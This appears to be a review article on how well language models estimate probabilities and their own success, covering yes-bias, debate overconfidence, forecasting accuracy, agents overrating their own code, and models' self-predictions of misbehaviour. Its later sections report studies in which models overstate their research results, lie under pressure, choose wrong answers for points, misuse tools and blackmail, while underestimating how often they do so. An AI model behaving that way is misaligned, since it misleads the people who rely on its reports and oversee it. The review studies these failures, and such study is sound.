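The results are better evidence of yes-bias. GLM-4.7-flash raises each answer by about 8 points on average, whichever outcome the question names, and Sonnet 4.6 lowers each by about 4. Comparing models before and after post-training shows that post-training can greatly raise or lower yes-bias.

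The warning to GPT-5.4 is harder to interpret. A model that corrected for optimism would lower its estimates of success and raise its estimates of failure by the same amount, leaving the mean of all its answers unchanged. Cho and Koshiyama give only one mean, which fell by 3.6 points. If it covers both kinds of question, Skew fell by twice as much, about 7 points, and the model may simply have lowered all its answers.

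Cho and Koshiyama anticipate part of this criticism. They describe Skew as a measure of internal consistency, not of distance from the truth, and advise readers to compare models rather than rely on the absolute numbers. They say that GPT-5.4-mini's score of +13.1 reflects "joint inflation" of both estimates, "not directional optimism". But the same is true of every positive score, because the formula can detect only that the two estimates add up to more than 100. Comparing models doesn't help, because it only compares their yes-biases. The design measures acquiescence, although Cho and Koshiyama say it separates optimism from acquiescence.

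Skew is still useful in practice. A model with a high Skew will give inflated answers to a company that always asks "Will this patch work?", and it will also give inflated answers if the company asks "Will this patch fail?"

Cho and Koshiyama also applied the formula to other kinds of rating. Most models scored negative when they rated how strongly they recommended acting and not acting, and all scored positive when they rated the significance of opportunities and risks. The researchers conclude that the bias depends on how the question is framed. However, these ratings don't have to add up to 100, since someone can think without contradiction that a new business has both large opportunities and large risks.

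### Relative optimism from the same answers

The answers contain information about optimism that the sum discards. If the true chance of success is *q*, half the *difference* between them is

(*s*⁺ − *s*⁻)/2 = (*q* − 50) + *v*.

The half-difference cancels yes-bias instead. Nobody knows *q*, but it is the same for every model that answers the same scenarios, so a model whose half-difference is 5 points higher than another's is 5 points more optimistic.

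Cho and Koshiyama published the two components for six models, from a smaller run with five repeats. The last column of the table is calculated from these components.

| Model | Success estimate minus 50 | Failure estimate minus 50 | Skew | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3 | +3.8 | +1.2 | +5.0 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +7.3 | +5.8 | +13.1 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.2 | +5.5 | +9.7 | −0.7 |
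| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −6.6 | −1.1 | −7.7 | −2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.2 | +6.4 | +6.1 | −3.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | −1.9 | +5.6 | +3.8 | −3.8 |

The models rank differently on this measure than on Skew. Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest Skew, but here it is slightly more optimistic than Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1, which Cho and Koshiyama class as optimists. The scores are also much closer together, with a range of about 5 points instead of 21.

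Small gaps in the last column probably mean little. Elsewhere in the paper, Cho and Koshiyama give GPT-5.4-mini's components as +6.7 and +6.4, which would reduce its half-difference from 0.8 to about 0.2. They give no confidence intervals for the components.

This method can't show whether any of the models is optimistic in absolute terms. Gemini Flash 3 is too optimistic by about 11 points if 40% of the scenarios would turn out well, but too pessimistic by about 9 if 60% would. An evaluator who knew one model's optimism on these scenarios could work out the others', but measuring it for even one model would require knowing the outcomes.

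### Contests with one winner

An evaluator can measure bias without knowing which claims are true if they know how many are true. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. For each of 160 items, they asked it in separate questions whether each of three labels applied. Exactly one label applies to each item, so Jev's probabilities should average 33%. They averaged 38%, which is too high regardless of which labels are correct. But a label such as "entailment" is neither good nor bad news, so this bias isn't evidence for or against optimism.

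In a contest, anything that raises one side's chance of winning lowers the other's. For *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. Each side made three speeches and privately stated its chance of winning after each. Both sides wrote their opening speeches at the same time, so they gave their first estimates before seeing any opposing argument. Those estimates averaged 72.9%.

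Half of the debaters win, so a well-calibrated group's confidence in winning would average 50%. This group's signed bias was +22.9 points. A strong debater might have a 73% chance of winning, but its opponent would then have a 27% chance. The test doesn't require knowing who won, which the researchers couldn't reliably determine. Their six AI judges were unanimous in only 38% of debates and gave the win to the side opposing the motion in 72%. Even if opposing the motion was a real advantage, debaters who knew about it would say 72% when opposing and 28% when proposing, and still average 50%.

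Here, each model answers a question about its own success, so optimism raises both answers. They add up to 100 + 2(*a* + *v*), where *v* is now optimism about oneself. In OptimismBench, one question names a good outcome and the other a bad one, so optimism pushes the answers in opposite directions and cancels in the sum.

Asking people whether they are less likely than average to fall ill can make a group look optimistic even when everyone is right. The debate test also avoids this problem, because if every debater knew the result in advance, half would answer 100% and half 0%, and the average would be 50%.

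The 22.9-point excess still includes yes-bias, because nobody asked the debaters for their chance of losing. Among the 16 models in OptimismBench's main comparison, the largest implied yes-bias is about 8 points, which would leave most of the excess unexplained. But the implied yes-bias of the small Gemma-2-2b after post-training is 18 points, which would explain most of it. These figures are only a rough guide, since the two studies used different models and questions. The contest also can't separate optimism from overconfidence.

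Prasad and Nguyen also had each model debate a copy of itself, and told it that its opponent was a copy. Differences in skill can't matter in these debates, so each model's average estimate of its chance of winning should be 50%. The overall average was 64.1%. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 70.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 56.3%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 43.3%, with widely varying answers. When the prompt stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average opening estimate was 50.0%, so the bias disappeared once the prompt supplied the answer, as it did on OptimismBench's control questions.

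In the debates between different models, confidence rose to 83.3% by the closing speeches. By that point, both sides gave themselves more than a 75% chance of winning in 61.7% of the debates. Prasad and Nguyen call this mathematically impossible, but that is too strong a claim about any single debate, because two opponents can both reasonably expect to win, as two poker players might when each holds an excellent hand.

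If debaters are calibrated, both sides can claim more than a 75% chance of winning in at most a third of debates. When both make that claim, only one of them wins, so only half of those claims come true. To bring the success rate of all such claims up to 75%, there must be at least two debates in which only one side makes the claim, and wins, for each debate in which both make it. The observed share of debates in which both made it was nearly two-thirds.

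The exact size of the bias is doubtful because the researchers asked for a bet rather than a plain probability. The winner took both stakes, so a debater with better than even odds did best to bet the maximum. One model wrote in its private notes that it should bet the maximum for this reason. Such inflated bets were apparently rare, since an AI reviewer that compared bets with private notes judged only 3% of the bets in the mixed debates to be higher than the notes justified.

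A rerun with four speeches per side is more troubling, because the five models that took part gave opening estimates averaging only 49.7%. Prasad and Nguyen suggest that the choice of models explains the drop, but the same five had averaged about 73% in the original mixed debates. Confidence did rise again during the rerun, to 58.6%. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

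A contest measures how a model rates itself against a rival, but a model could overrate itself against rivals and still judge correctly whether its patch will work. An evaluator could get closer to claims about whether a patch will work by giving five copies of a model the same programming task and asking each for the chance that its patch will be the best. Their answers should average 20%, since only one patch can be the best. "What models say about their own conduct and safety" covers the separate question of whether models judge their own work differently from other people's.

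### Consistency checks for AI forecasters

Asking opposite questions is one of many possible checks. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built ten in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, including the negation, paraphrase, consequence and conditional checks in the table. The table also includes the tests above and a rule about changes of mind.

| Check | Rule | What a violation can show | Does a consistent optimist pass? |
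|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | A lean to yes or to no | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question leaves the answer the same | Sensitivity to wording | Yes |
| Consequence | An event is no likelier than anything it implies | Failure to connect related questions | Yes |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | Errors in combining probabilities | Yes |
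| One true option | Separate answers about the options add up to 100% | A lean for or against whichever option the question names | Yes |
| Change of mind | Estimates average the same before and after new evidence | Predictable drift towards good or bad news | Yes |
| Contest | Contestants' estimates of their own chances add up to 100% | Overestimation of oneself, mixed with yes-bias | No |

The change-of-mind rule applies to the engineer's patch in the opening example. One agent gave it a 72% chance of success before the work began, and another gave it 92% once the work was finished. A single rise like this doesn't break the rule, because the work may have gone well. But if estimates rise on average over many tasks, the early ones are too low or the late ones are too high. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study that found language models breaking a rule of this kind. An evaluator would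 still need outcomes to know which estimates to correct, and a model that was equally optimistic before and after the work would pass the test.

Paleka and colleagues measured inconsistency as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. A forecaster who gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite barely fails their test. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed on 58% of the negation pairs built from prediction-market questions and 52% of those built from news articles. Like the expected calibration error, this score doesn't show the direction of the bias, because answers of 50% and 40% get the same score as 50% and 60%. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) discusses a one-sided version that counts only totals above 100%, which a model can pass by giving 20% to a statement and 30% to its opposite.

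Even the direction of a model's yes-bias can depend on how the evaluator obtains the probabilities. Li and colleagues compared two methods on the open model Qwen3.8-27B. The probabilities of a statement and its negation added up to 105% on average when the model wrote them out, but to 74% when the researchers calculated them from the model's chances of answering "yes" or "no" as its next word.

Paleka and colleagues found that forecasters with fewer consistency violations tended to be more accurate, as measured by Brier score, with a correlation of up to 0.92 for the conditional check. Part of this may be because better models do better at both. For the negation check, which OptimismBench relies on, the correlation was 0.60 on market questions but −0.36 on news questions. Adjusting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions did not reliably improve their accuracy. The researchers also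 point out that answering 50% to everything passes several of the checks.

Yuan and colleagues found similar limits with a newer system, GPT-5.1 with web search. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 points above or below 100%. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. A language model without special training made them fully consistent but worsened the Brier score by 4%. The researchers also trained a model to reconcile the forecasts by reading the reasoning behind them, which improved the score by 9.3%. This method needs right answers, however, because they trained the model on questions with known outcomes.

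Other researchers have found much better consistency. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, a 2025 study of AI forecasting, most models did very well on tests of mutually exclusive outcomes and of chains of events that imply one another. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's answers to opposite questions added up to almost exactly 100%. The way researchers ask may explain some of the difference. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) asks related questions both in separate chats and together in one, and treats the single chat as the weaker test. In a single chat, a model that has just answered 70% can subtract to get 30% for the opposite question. If future models learn to give answers that add up to 100% across separate chats too, they will all score zero on OptimismBench, however optimistic they are.

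## Measured bias on world events and on the model's own tasks

A model can give perfectly consistent answers and still be too optimistic, so measuring optimism requires comparing its answers with what happened. Researchers have done this for AI models' predictions about world events and about their own success at tasks. The published biases are mostly much larger for predictions about the models' own success.

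### AI forecasters compared with experts

During 2026 the best AI forecasting systems drew roughly level with the best human forecasters. Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that tests how well forecasters estimate the probability of future events. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the rest from sources such as share prices and conflict records. The human comparison group is made up of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Earlier in the year the superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points, about one year of AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. By July several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters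 on ForecastBench* reports a p-value of 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, which means its results are compatible with equal accuracy.

The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and the newest systems answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* (2026) that its forecasters worked largely alone in that exercise and rarely updated their answers. They normally work in teams, which do better than individuals.

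Metaculus tournaments provide a more recent human baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to rule out luck (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

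In 2025, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville judged that AI agents were now close. They held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup.

These results are weaker evidence about the bias of any particular model. Cassi's entry is a pipeline that searches for news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. The blogger Scott Alexander estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. An evaluator who wants to correct Claude's claims about its own work would have to measure Claude's own bias.

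The evaluator would also have to hide the market prices from the model. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with prediction-market prices when ForecastBench showed it those prices. If a model copies the prices, its forecasts reflect the market's bias rather than its own.

### Signed bias on world events

ForecastBench ranks systems by squared error, so a system could match the superforecasters while still overestimating the chance of good outcomes or of bad ones. Its forecasts are public, so anyone could calculate the signed bias, but few studies report one.

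Spiro's three older models overestimated the probability of "Yes" on Metaculus questions by 7 to 14 percentage points and were considerably less accurate than the combined forecast of the site's users. When a model gave a probability near 50%, the event typically happened less than half the time. Noise may explain part of this overestimation if most of the questions resolved "No".

The bias was smaller on prediction markets about territory in the war in Ukraine. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* reports that models without access to news leaned 2.0 points towards "captured", and that English-language news increased this to 3.4 points. Only 3 of the 65 markets resolved "Yes", so the researchers mostly compared the models with market prices instead of outcomes. Because the prices were about 3.5 points too high, the researchers think their estimates are conservative.

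The researchers also looked for a cause in the models' written reasoning, where the models considered what would follow "if Russia succeeds" 60 times and "if Ukraine succeeds" never. Forecasts that lowered the chance of a capture were informative, but those that raised it mostly reflected this slant. When the researchers discarded the upward forecasts, all three models went from doing worse than a forecast of no change to doing better. They could make this correction only because the study kept the sign of the error.

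None of this measures optimism, because Spiro's "Yes" mixes good and bad outcomes, and the capture of a town is good news for one army and bad for the other. Cho and Koshiyama wrote in July 2026 that nobody had directly measured whether language models' forecasts favour good outcomes over bad ones. They built OptimismBench to measure this, but its scenarios have no known outcomes, so it can't show whether forecasts are too favourable.

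Existing data could show whether forecasts lean optimistic. Someone would have to label each resolved question as good news, bad news or neither, ideally before seeing the forecasts, and then compare the errors on the good and bad ones. If Spiro's 568 questions split evenly between good and bad, they would give an 80% chance of detecting an optimistic bias of about five or six points. Detecting a smaller bias would take more questions, and the labeler would have to leave out many political questions because people disagree about which outcome is good.

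### Estimates before, during and after the work

Questions about a model's own success don't need such labels, since success is the good outcome. In the most detailed of these studies, Kaddour and colleagues had agents on three models attempt 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a solution changes 107 lines of code on average. Other agents on the same model then estimated the chance of success.

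One estimating agent saw only the task and the existing code, before any work began. Another saw the work in progress, after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. A third reviewed the finished patch, and a fourth did the same but was told to look for bugs first. All had read-only access, so they couldn't see test results. An agent reviewing code for an engineer could often run it, and might be less overconfident as a result.

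The table gives the average estimates. Kaddour and colleagues report the estimates made before the work and after the bug search as gaps above the success rate, so for these the table shows the sum of the gap and the success rate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual success rate** | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| 25% of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
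| 50% of the way through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| 75% of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

After the work, the signed bias was +38 points for GPT, +55 for Gemini and +34 for Claude. Squared bias made up between a third and a half of each model's Brier score, compared with less than a tenth in the prediction-market study.

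No single number describes the bias in the Claude column, because it changed as the work progressed. On the same 100 tasks, Claude's estimates were 37 points too high before the work, 10 points too low three-quarters of the way through and 34 points too high at the end. Subtracting the 34-point error found on finished patches from the three-quarters estimate of 17% would have given a negative number.

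An evaluator could have noticed this problem without knowing which patches worked. Average estimates should stay the same as evidence comes in, but Claude's fell from 64% to 17% and then rose to 61%. The question asked partway through may have contributed to the fall, since it included an instruction to consider whether the work showed "signs of confusion".

Confidence fell over the course of the work in 97% of Claude's attempts and 71% of GPT's, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". It fell about as much in attempts that would succeed as in those that would fail, so the decline made average confidence more accurate but didn't help anyone decide which attempts to stop.

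The estimates were poor at separating successes from failures throughout. The researchers measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.50. Reviewers of finished patches scored 0.58 for GPT, 0.55 for Claude and 0.51 for Gemini. Agents that had seen only the task scored slightly higher, at 0.62, 0.64 and 0.53 respectively.

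Oddly, agents with less information did better, but the difference could be luck, because the 95% confidence interval for GPT's 0.62 runs from 0.50 to 0.75. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was that the setting's right internal name would be hard to find without documentation. The reviewer saw a tidy patch and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

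For all three models, answering every question with the model's overall success rate would have scored better than the agents' estimates. Answering 35% for every GPT task gives a Brier score of 0.23 (lower is better), while the reviewers scored 0.40 and the bug-hunters 0.31. But for most target claims, the evaluator doesn't know the base rate.

Asking several models would not have exposed the error either. In 87% of tasks, all three models agreed before the work began on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

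Some of the 34 to 55 points comes from the difficulty of the tasks, and some may come from yes-bias, since nobody asked the agents for the chance of failure.

### The bug-finding prompt and simple rescaling

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates by about 12 to 15 points. It also lowered the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini, and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The review took nearly twice as many steps and cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

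Sometimes the prompt led the reviewer to find a real bug. One patch was supposed to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier for each book. An ordinary reviewer thought the one-line change looked right and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunter read further, correctly noticed that a later function would drop the identifier from the output, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

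However, a lower average is not evidence of many such discoveries. When a model is far too confident, anything that lowers all its estimates will improve its calibration. Kaddour and colleagues therefore checked whether the prompt lowered estimates more for patches that failed than for those that succeeded. GPT's estimates fell by nearly the same amount for both, 12 points on failures and 11 on successes. Claude's fell by 16 and 8, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. This suggests that these two models were detecting real failures, but there were so few successes that neither difference is statistically significant.

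For GPT, Platt scaling worked better than the bug-search prompt. Platt scaling fits a line in log-odds between stated probabilities and outcomes, as Cox's method does, and then uses the line to convert each estimate. This reduced the expected calibration error of the ordinary reviews to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search.

The whole proposal relies on this kind of correction, which succeeded here under the easiest conditions. The evaluator knew the outcomes for the same kind of claim that needed correcting, and Kaddour and colleagues don't describe fitting the line on some tasks and testing it on others. GPT's estimates barely separated successes from failures, so a fitted line would convert nearly all of them to about 35%. Such forecasts are bound to have almost no calibration error when scored against the same tasks, because 35% of those tasks succeeded. New tasks with a different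 success rate would be a harder test.

Rescaling also doesn't change the order of the estimates. The engineer would know that a patch rated 92% has perhaps a 40% chance of working, but would be no better at picking out the good patches.

### Whether models learn from failure

If a model revised its estimates after a few failures, evaluators might not need to correct them. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) used a game to test whether models do this. A model received nine offers in a row, each for a short programming task that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. For each offer, it estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them, and the model could see all earlier offers and results. They repeated the game 512 times.

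Every model was still overconfident at the ninth offer, with average estimates above 50%. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions, and roughly broke even. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates only a little but became much choosier, and by the fifth offer it was accepting about half the tasks, which was the right number. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more as the game went on.

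The models hardly got better at telling which tasks they could do. They earned more because they declined the tasks they rated lowest, which they would fail more often than average even if their ratings were only slightly informative.

Claude's stated confidence changed only a little, but its behaviour changed a lot. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion, since a cautious player with slightly lower expectations will decline many more bets that are close to even. The same pattern could also come from a model that had learned its true success rate but kept stating inflated numbers out of habit. If so, its decisions would be a better guide to what it expects than its stated probabilities. The researchers also found that stated confidence strongly predicts decisions, which is evidence against the two being completely unrelated.

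In a separate experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for an estimate after every step of 499 software tasks. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. In the later study, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 lost confidence as it worked. The two studies used different models, tasks and question wording, so it is unclear which difference reversed the trend. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

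In the same study, models predicted their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them, and all of them overestimated it. Stronger Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend. Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers had to switch off extended reasoning in this test and in the game so that the models would make their predictions before doing any work.

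### Terminal tasks and remaining costs

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), a later study, used newer models on tasks that an agent completes by typing commands, such as configuring a server. It compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models, with two small models that can run on a consumer device. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone.

| Model | Success, easier benchmark | Bias | Success, harder benchmark | Bias |
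|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | +13 points | 62% | +15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | +22 points | 32% | +24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | +38 points | 22% | +41 points |

The biases changed little between benchmarks. Qwen's success rate was 20 points lower on the harder benchmark, but its bias was only 3 points larger because its estimates fell almost as much. A correction learned on one benchmark would have worked well on the other. The benchmarks contain similar work, though, and "Does a bias measured in one domain appear in another?" covers domains that differ more.

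Models that state the same probability of success can succeed at very different rates. In one task involving login tokens, GLM-5.2 and Qwen both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, or 81%, and Qwen succeeded in none.

The small models were also worse at recognising success afterwards. On another task, only one of Qwen's 32 attempts worked, but Qwen judged 31 successful. Suvarna and colleagues asked each model to pick the best of 32 attempts at every task on the easier benchmark. GLM-5.2 achieved 53% of the possible improvement over a random choice, and the small models achieved about 30%.

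All these studies used some version of the question "will this succeed?", so a bias towards answering yes could explain part of every result. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked for an estimate rather than a yes or no. They recorded agents at work, replayed each run up to a given point, and asked the same model to give a range for the resources it would still need to finish, or to say that finishing was impossible. The resources were mostly tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In a simulated warehouse business, they also included money, time and storage space.

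Five models worked in four settings: the warehouse, a box-pushing puzzle, web-style research questions and software repairs. In all 20 combinations, when a model's predicted range missed the resources actually used, the range was more often too low than too high. This imbalance tended to be larger for weaker models and was smallest for the two Claude models.

Underestimating cost is better evidence of optimism than a high estimate of success, because a bias toward answering yes can't produce it. It still isn't conclusive. A run can cost five times the usual amount but can't cost less than nothing, so a model that names the most likely cost will guess too low more often than too high, even if it has no preference for good news. Models may also tend to name small numbers. The warehouse setting could test this second explanation, because an optimistic model should guess too high when asked how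 much money the business will make, while a model that favours small numbers should guess too low.

Lin and colleagues also found that models recognise failure late. In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. An optimistic model's predictions of failure may still be worth acting on. Stopping whenever a model answered "impossible" would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, and reduced overall success by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

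### Whether authorship matters

A model might overrate finished work in general or its own work in particular. An evaluator needs to know which, because checkable questions about other people's work would reveal only the first bias.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether a model's confidence in the same answer depends on who appears to have written it. They gave a model a multiple-choice question with one of the four answers already chosen. In one version the answer appeared in the model's own turn of the conversation, as if the model had written it, and in the other the user supplied it. They then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct.

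When six open models stated their confidence as a percentage, it was on average 18 points higher for answers that seemed to be their own. The gap was 16 points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", and 27 when the models chose from phrases such as "somewhat high". For GPT-5.2, the gaps were 11, 8 and 22 points, respectively. The effect also appeared on mathematics problems and questions about common misconceptions, though it was usually smaller.

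The result also counts against flattery as the main influence, since a flattering model would have rated the user's answers higher. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence for it. That would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, but the researchers inserted all four options in turn, including ones the model would never have picked.

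The model was too confident even in the user's answers. Only one of the four options is correct, so the four ratings should add up to 100%, but their total averaged between 135% and 243%, depending on the method. For answers in the model's own turn, the totals were between 198% and 315%. The model already tends to accept whatever answer the question contains, and it does so more when the answer appears to be its own.

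The researchers recommend pasting the model's answer into the user's message before asking about it, which improved calibration without retraining. This would not have helped the engineer much, because the reviewing agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study already received the patch as someone else's work and still overestimated it by 34 to 55 points. An agent that rated its own patch at the end of the same conversation might have been even more overconfident.

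Kaddour and colleagues tested the effect of authorship differently, by having GPT and Gemini review their own and each other's patches, with 25 patches in each condition. GPT gave its own patches 74% on average and Gemini's 51%. Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. The researchers describe this as self-preference in GPT and the opposite in Gemini.

A simpler reading is that both reviewers preferred GPT's patches, by about 20 points each. GPT's patches were in fact better, with a success rate of 35% on the full set of tasks against 22% for Gemini's. Averaging the two reviewers' preferences for their own work leaves only about 2 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 25 patches. So this test provides little evidence that a model favours code it actually wrote. The multiple-choice experiment does provide good evidence that a model favours answers it appears to have given.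 The two findings are compatible, because Kaddour's reviewers were not shown the patch as their own work earlier in a conversation.

### Overstated research results

Research reports often lack the clear standards of success that patches and quiz answers have, and they are closer to the claims that people most want to correct. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups.

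These were favourable claims about the models' own work, and Epoch AI could refute them only because it had the human result for comparison. But two overstated reports aren't enough to establish a signed bias, which an evaluator could measure only with many such projects and a stated probability for each that the result would hold up. "When the model can tell what will be checked" considers whether models oversell more when their work is hard to check.

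In November 2026 Epoch AI also tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. The models relied on first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. That preference might come from authorship or from writing style. Presenting a model's own report to it as a stranger's, and the stranger's as its own, would help distinguish the two explanations.

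## What models say about their own conduct and safety

Researchers can't run a test suite to check a model's claim that it would never lie to a customer, as they could to check a patch. To make such claims checkable, they ask the model to estimate how often it would misbehave in a certain kind of situation, then put it in that situation many times and count how often it misbehaves.

Ratings of character can't be scored this way. Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of traits, such as cruel and kind, and contrasted the results with known failings such as flattering users. But nobody knows what kindness score would have been accurate, so we can't measure whether the ratings are biased.

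### Predicted and measured behaviour

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) instead asked models how often they would behave in a given way. In one of their evaluations, a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly and the user then insists on a different option. They measured how often the model gave up its correct answer in each academic subject, and asked the model how often it would do so in 100 such situations.

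The nine evaluations covered giving in to users, demographic bias, factual knowledge, lying under pressure, misusing tools under pressure, choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points, breaking an airline's rules while acting as its booking agent, handing customers over to a human, and extreme scenarios such as blackmail. The 12 model entries were six smaller models and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), with each leading model entered twice, once with extended reasoning and once without.

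The researchers compared 15 ways of predicting the measured rates, scoring them mainly by the correlation between predicted and measured rates across situations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the behaviour. A model that gives the same answer for every situation scores 0. The correlation measures discrimination and does not show whether the answers are too low overall.

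| Source of the prediction | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description | +0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from a description | +0.16 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing its record in other situations | +0.19 |
| A different model, after seeing the same record | +0.28 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test items | +0.24 |
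| The model, about AI agents in general, after seeing the exact test items | +0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the exact test items | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

Direct self-report was almost useless. Seeing the test items helped, but it helped about as much when the question was about AI agents in general, since the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is well within chance. Blandfort and Pawar also found that each model's item-by-item predictions correlated +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with that of other models. The models seem to predict their own behaviour from a rough theory of how AI assistants behave.

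Self-knowledge could have helped more than it did. On the airline task, about 97% of the reliable variation in rule-breaking was specific to the individual model, so a general theory of how models behave could predict very little of it. On the knowledge test, only about 4% of the reliable variation was model-specific, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. Failing to find self-knowledge on that test is therefore little evidence that models lack it.

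The leading models' self-reports were no better than the smaller models' by any detectable amount. The difference was +0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so the leading models could still be modestly better. Training four models on records of their own behaviour improved their self-predictions but also changed their behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before the training.

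### The lean towards the self

The self-reports were also too low. Direct answers were on average 19 percentage points below the measured rates, and 42 points below on PropensityBench, the evaluation of tool misuse.

A low answer can have several causes. The model might underestimate how tempting the situation is for any AI, or lean towards "no", or expect too well of itself. The question about AI agents in general separates the last of these from the others, because it describes the same situation and the same action and changes only whom the question is about. Write *t* for the model's true rate of some harmful behaviour, *t*′ for the true rate among AI agents in general, *e* for any error that affects both answers, and *v* for optimism about oneself. Then

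answer about itself = *t* + *e* − *v*

answer about AI agents in general = *t*′ + *e*

and subtracting the first from the second leaves *v* + (*t*′ − *t*). Yes-bias and general ignorance about AI behaviour cancel.

The remaining term, *t*′ − *t*, is a problem for any single model, because that model might really behave better than most. The term disappears when the evaluator averages over a group of models typical of AI agents, since a group can't be better than its own average. But if the models took "AI agents in general" to include much worse systems than those in the study, part of the difference would be justified.

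On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the models' answers about themselves were 15 points lower than their answers about AI agents in general, with a confidence interval from 11 to 19. After the models had seen the test items, the difference was 9 points. On the knowledge test, where a high rate is desirable, their direct answers about themselves were 7 points higher. A lean towards "no" would have lowered both kinds of answer, so this is good evidence of a favourable lean. However, Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison after seeing the test results. They had predicted only that the self-reports would be too low, which they were.

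The table gives the direct answers, in percentage points. The last column comes from unrounded figures.

| Evaluation | About itself, minus measured rate | About AI agents in general, minus measured rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in to the user | −8 | +5 | −13 |
| Wrong answers for points | −2 | +31 | −32 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 | −14 |
| Misusing tools (PropensityBench) | −42 | −35 | −6 |
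| Breaking airline rules | −12 | −5 | −6 |
| Blackmail and similar | −33 | −17 | −17 |
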